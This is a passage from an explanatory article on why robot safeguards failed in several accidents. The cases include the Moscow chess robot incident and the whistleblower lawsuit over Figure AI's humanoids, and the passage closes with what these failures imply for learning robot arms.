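MSC Direct, an industrial supplier, cites a 2022 death as an example of what can happen when workers do not lock out a robot properly. The robot, a spot welder, crushed an employee who was working on it. MSC Direct also cites a study that attributed most accidents to workers' "irresponsible approaches" to the robot or to its sudden start-up. The two causes overlap, because approaching a stationary robot is dangerous mainly when it can start without warning. Blaming the worker also does not explain why the robot still had power.

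Faults bring people into the robot's space. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In 1979, the plant's automated storage system gave wrong inventory readings, so he climbed into the racks to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a transfer vehicle struck and killed him. A separation rule written for normal production is of little use if people regularly have to enter the robot's space to intervene.

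### The chess robot that broke a child's finger

In July 2022, a robot arm at the Moscow Open chess tournament broke the finger of a seven-year-old opponent. The robot had just taken one of the boy's pieces, and he reached in to make his reply before it had finished its move. The gripper closed on his finger and, as video shows, held it for several seconds until adults freed him. He finished the tournament with his finger in a cast.

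Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, told the Russian news agency TASS that the federation had rented the robot and that it had played at many earlier events. He said the boy had hurried and not given the robot time to respond. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said there were safety rules and the child had apparently broken them.

Even if that account is accurate, the safeguard was weak because it depended on a seven-year-old waiting for his turn in a fast game, and the robot did not respond safely when he failed to wait. The organisers did not publish the robot's settings, so it may have had a force limit that was too high to protect a finger. Whatever limits it had did not stop the gripper from closing on the boy's hand or make it open afterwards.

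A chess robot needs very little force. A 50-gram piece weighs about half a newton. If two rubber-tipped fingers hold it with a friction coefficient of 0.5, each must press with

N = 0.49 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.49 newtons

Even allowing ten times as much force for fast movements and worn rubber, a designer could cap the grip at about 5 newtons. The adult volunteers in the Mainz pain study mostly tolerated 35 newtons or more at the fingertip, so a 5-newton grip is very unlikely to break even a child's finger. If the arm also pressed the finger down onto the board, the downward force would need a separate cap.

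Detecting the hand would also have been relatively easy. A light curtain along the boy's side of the board could have stopped the arm whenever he reached across. Frequent stops slow the robot down in most shared work, but chess players take turns, so the arm doesn't need to move while its opponent's hand is over the board. The gripper would still have to open after a stop, because an arm that stops while gripping a finger keeps squeezing it.

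The boy's injury came from quasi-static contact, since he could not pull his finger away. ISO's clamping limit for an adult hand is 140 newtons, 28 times the grip suggested here. The current ISO standard does not apply to places open to the public, and the pain study behind many of its limits included no children. An organiser who used the industrial limit for a children's event could therefore choose a force that was more than the game needed and unsuitable for children.

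### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Figure AI builds humanoid robots that use Helix, its own vision-language-action model. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a California federal court on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), Gruendel claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

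Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that Gruendel had lost his job because of poor performance, and that Figure would disprove his "falsehoods" in court. In early December 2026, Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) reported that none of the claims had been tested at trial. The following description of the robots and the company's safety work is therefore Gruendel's account, unless another source is given.

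In July 2025, Gruendel tested how hard the Figure 02 robot could hit. According to the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By Gruendel's calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull.

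The comparison with pain is hard to interpret without a force in newtons. Twenty times the median pain threshold at the chewing muscle in the Mainz study is 300 newtons, while twenty times ISO's limit for a brief impact on the hand is 5,600 newtons. Fracturing an adult skull generally takes well over a thousand newtons, so Gruendel's two comparisons are consistent only if he used a threshold much closer to the ISO limit than to the Mainz median.

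If the figure is right, the force would have to fall to a twentieth and, by the impact formula used earlier, so would the robot's speed near people. An arm that struck at 5 metres per second, for example, would have to slow to 0.25 metres per second. Padding would allow a higher speed by making the contact softer.

The test would still not show how often the robot moves that fast in ordinary use. Engineers may have commanded the blow directly, without a learned policy, or switched off limits that normally apply. But unless a reliable speed or force limit operates below the policy, what the hardware can do matters a great deal, because a malfunction can cause movements that the policy would never command.

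Gruendel describes one such malfunction, in which a robot punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee standing next to it. The complaint, as quoted by Gizmodo, describes a "¼-inch deep gash" (about 6 millimetres) in the stainless-steel door. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the French law firm DDG, calls it a deep dent.

The depth of the mark is a poor guide to the force, because refrigerator doors are usually thin sheet metal over foam, and a knuckle makes a deeper mark than a flat palm at the same force. The employee's position matters more. If the account is accurate, nothing in the robot or its surroundings reliably kept the employee out of reach, and what the robot hit was a matter of chance.

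The quoted passage does not identify what malfunctioned. Helix may have generated the movement, or a faulty sensor, controller or motor may have caused it. Figure's use of a learned model in its robots does not show which program was controlling the arm at that moment.

*‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog's account of the complaint, also lists allegations that the robots lacked reliable presence sensing and that one came within two feet (about 60 centimetres) of kicking a person in the head. That is about a third of the separation distance in the earlier ISO example. Employees also allegedly stood near the robots without the required barriers, training or dependable emergency-stop controls.

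Gruendel also alleges that Figure dropped the certification of its emergency stop, and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". A robot without that certification may still have a stop button that works every time someone tries it, but nobody has shown how likely the button is to fail when it is needed.

Even a certified button would probably not have prevented the refrigerator punch. In the quarter of a second that a person needs to react, a robot hand moving at 5 metres per second travels 1.25 metres. A barrier or an automatic speed limit would have been a better safeguard against a sudden blow. The button is more useful against a robot that keeps moving or pressing, although cutting power to a humanoid can make it fall on someone.

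Gruendel says he found no formal safety procedures, risk assessments or incident-reporting system when he arrived at Figure in autumn 2024. Without a record of near misses, a company cannot tell whether the refrigerator punch was a rare event. He says he told the chief engineer that Figure needed to move employees away from the robots immediately.

The case is about why Figure dismissed Gruendel, not whether its robots were dangerous. DDG explains that California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation, so Gruendel could win even if some of his force estimates were wrong. Figure could win by showing that it dismissed him for another reason, even if the robot could hit as hard as he says.

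The timing helps Gruendel's retaliation claim. He says that he received a positive review and a $10,000 raise in late July 2025, and that Figure dismissed him on 2 September, citing a change in business direction. Under one of the laws he relies on, a dismissal within 90 days of a protected complaint is presumed to be retaliation, although the employer can rebut this. The spokesperson later said he was dismissed for poor performance, which conflicts with the review as he describes it, but neither this conflict nor the timing is evidence of how hard the robot hit.

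In June 2025, Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" on LinkedIn. Figure might cite this post, but it was about the design of the battery, and the impact tests came the following month.

Repeating the tests could now be difficult because Figure melted down most of its Figure 02 robots in September 2026. A new measurement would need one of the remaining machines. Without one, the original test data would have to suffice. Results from the newer Figure 03, which has soft coverings, would not establish what the older model could do. The question of barriers remains, though. Modern Robotics reports that in November 2026 chief executive Brett Adcock said Figure's campus had well over a thousand robots, alongside 700 to 800 staff.

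### Why the limits did not act

The table sets out the safeguard in each case. The last row rests on allegations that no court has tested.

| Incident | Limit in place | What it measured | Why it did not act | Learned policy involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die-casting robot, 1984 | Safety rail and steel pole | Nothing | The worker got past the rail; the pole restricted the robot but trapped the worker | No |
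| Ajin USA, 2016 | Lockout procedure | Nothing; it removes power once someone applies it | The robot still had power during the repair | None reported |
| Spot-welding robot, 2022 | Lockout procedure | Nothing; it removes power once someone applies it | Workers had not locked out the robot properly | None reported |
| Moscow chess robot, 2022 | Rule that the player must wait; any force limit unpublished | Nothing, in the case of the rule | The boy reached in early and the gripper held on | None reported |
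| Figure refrigerator punch, alleged | No reliable presence sensing or barrier, according to Gruendel | Not established | No dependable limit kept the employee out of reach | Not established |

In the first four cases, the known safeguards depended on a person staying out, waiting or fitting a lock. None measured where the person was or how hard the robot was pressing. A lock works without measuring anything, because a robot without power cannot restart, but it has to be in place every time someone goes in.

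### Which failures would carry over to a learning arm

People are likely to enter a learning arm's workspace more often than a production robot's. In several HIL-SERL tasks, someone had to reset the scene by hand between attempts. If an arm needs a reset every 30 seconds, a two-hour training run needs 240 resets. Locking out the robot for one minute each time would add four hours, so a laboratory would be tempted to skip the lockout and trust the training program to keep the arm still.

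The Alabama accident shows the danger of relying on a pause. A training program may start the next attempt because a timer ran out or a camera classified the scene as ready, while the operator's hand is still next to the socket. A safety-rated monitored stop would suit resets better, because it would keep the arm still while someone was within reach and cut the power if a joint moved. Repairs would still require a full lockout, but resets would not.

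The chess accident could happen with a learned policy, even one with a carefully designed force cap. HIL-SERL's cap limits how hard the arm pushes toward its setpoint but not how hard the gripper squeezes. If the gripper closed on a finger, it could break the finger while the arm stayed within its force cap. The gripper needs its own limit and a way to release what it is holding. A heavy part may need a stronger grip, in which case the operator has to keep their hands away while the gripper closes.

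Cameras could help with one of these failures. The robots in the older accidents kept running their programs even when someone was in the way, while a policy that receives camera images can learn to respond to a person. This helps only if the policy responds reliably. Even after training on collision-free demonstrations, π0.5 hit simulated hands and the objects they held in 10 per cent of attempts. A policy may also fail to recognise a hand in a place where it has only seen parts.

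Crushing deaths are less likely with the small arms that most laboratories use. A Franka Panda lifts about three kilograms and cannot pin someone with the force of a die-casting robot, although it can still break a finger or injure an eye. This protection comes from the arm's size, so it would disappear if a company ran the same policy on a large industrial robot or a strong humanoid.

An engineer can run a fixed program slowly, look for places where the arm passes close to a pole or wall, and move the obstacle or change the path. A learned policy's routes can change, so the engineer has to check everywhere the arm can reach within its enforced limits.

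Retraining also makes accidents harder to investigate. Google's grasping arms received a new policy every 10 minutes, so by the time someone reported a near miss, the policy that caused it might no longer be running. An incident log for such an arm would have to record the policy version, the commands, the sensor readings and any safeguard that activated. Otherwise an engineer could recreate the scene with a different policy, see the arm behave safely and conclude that the problem had gone away.
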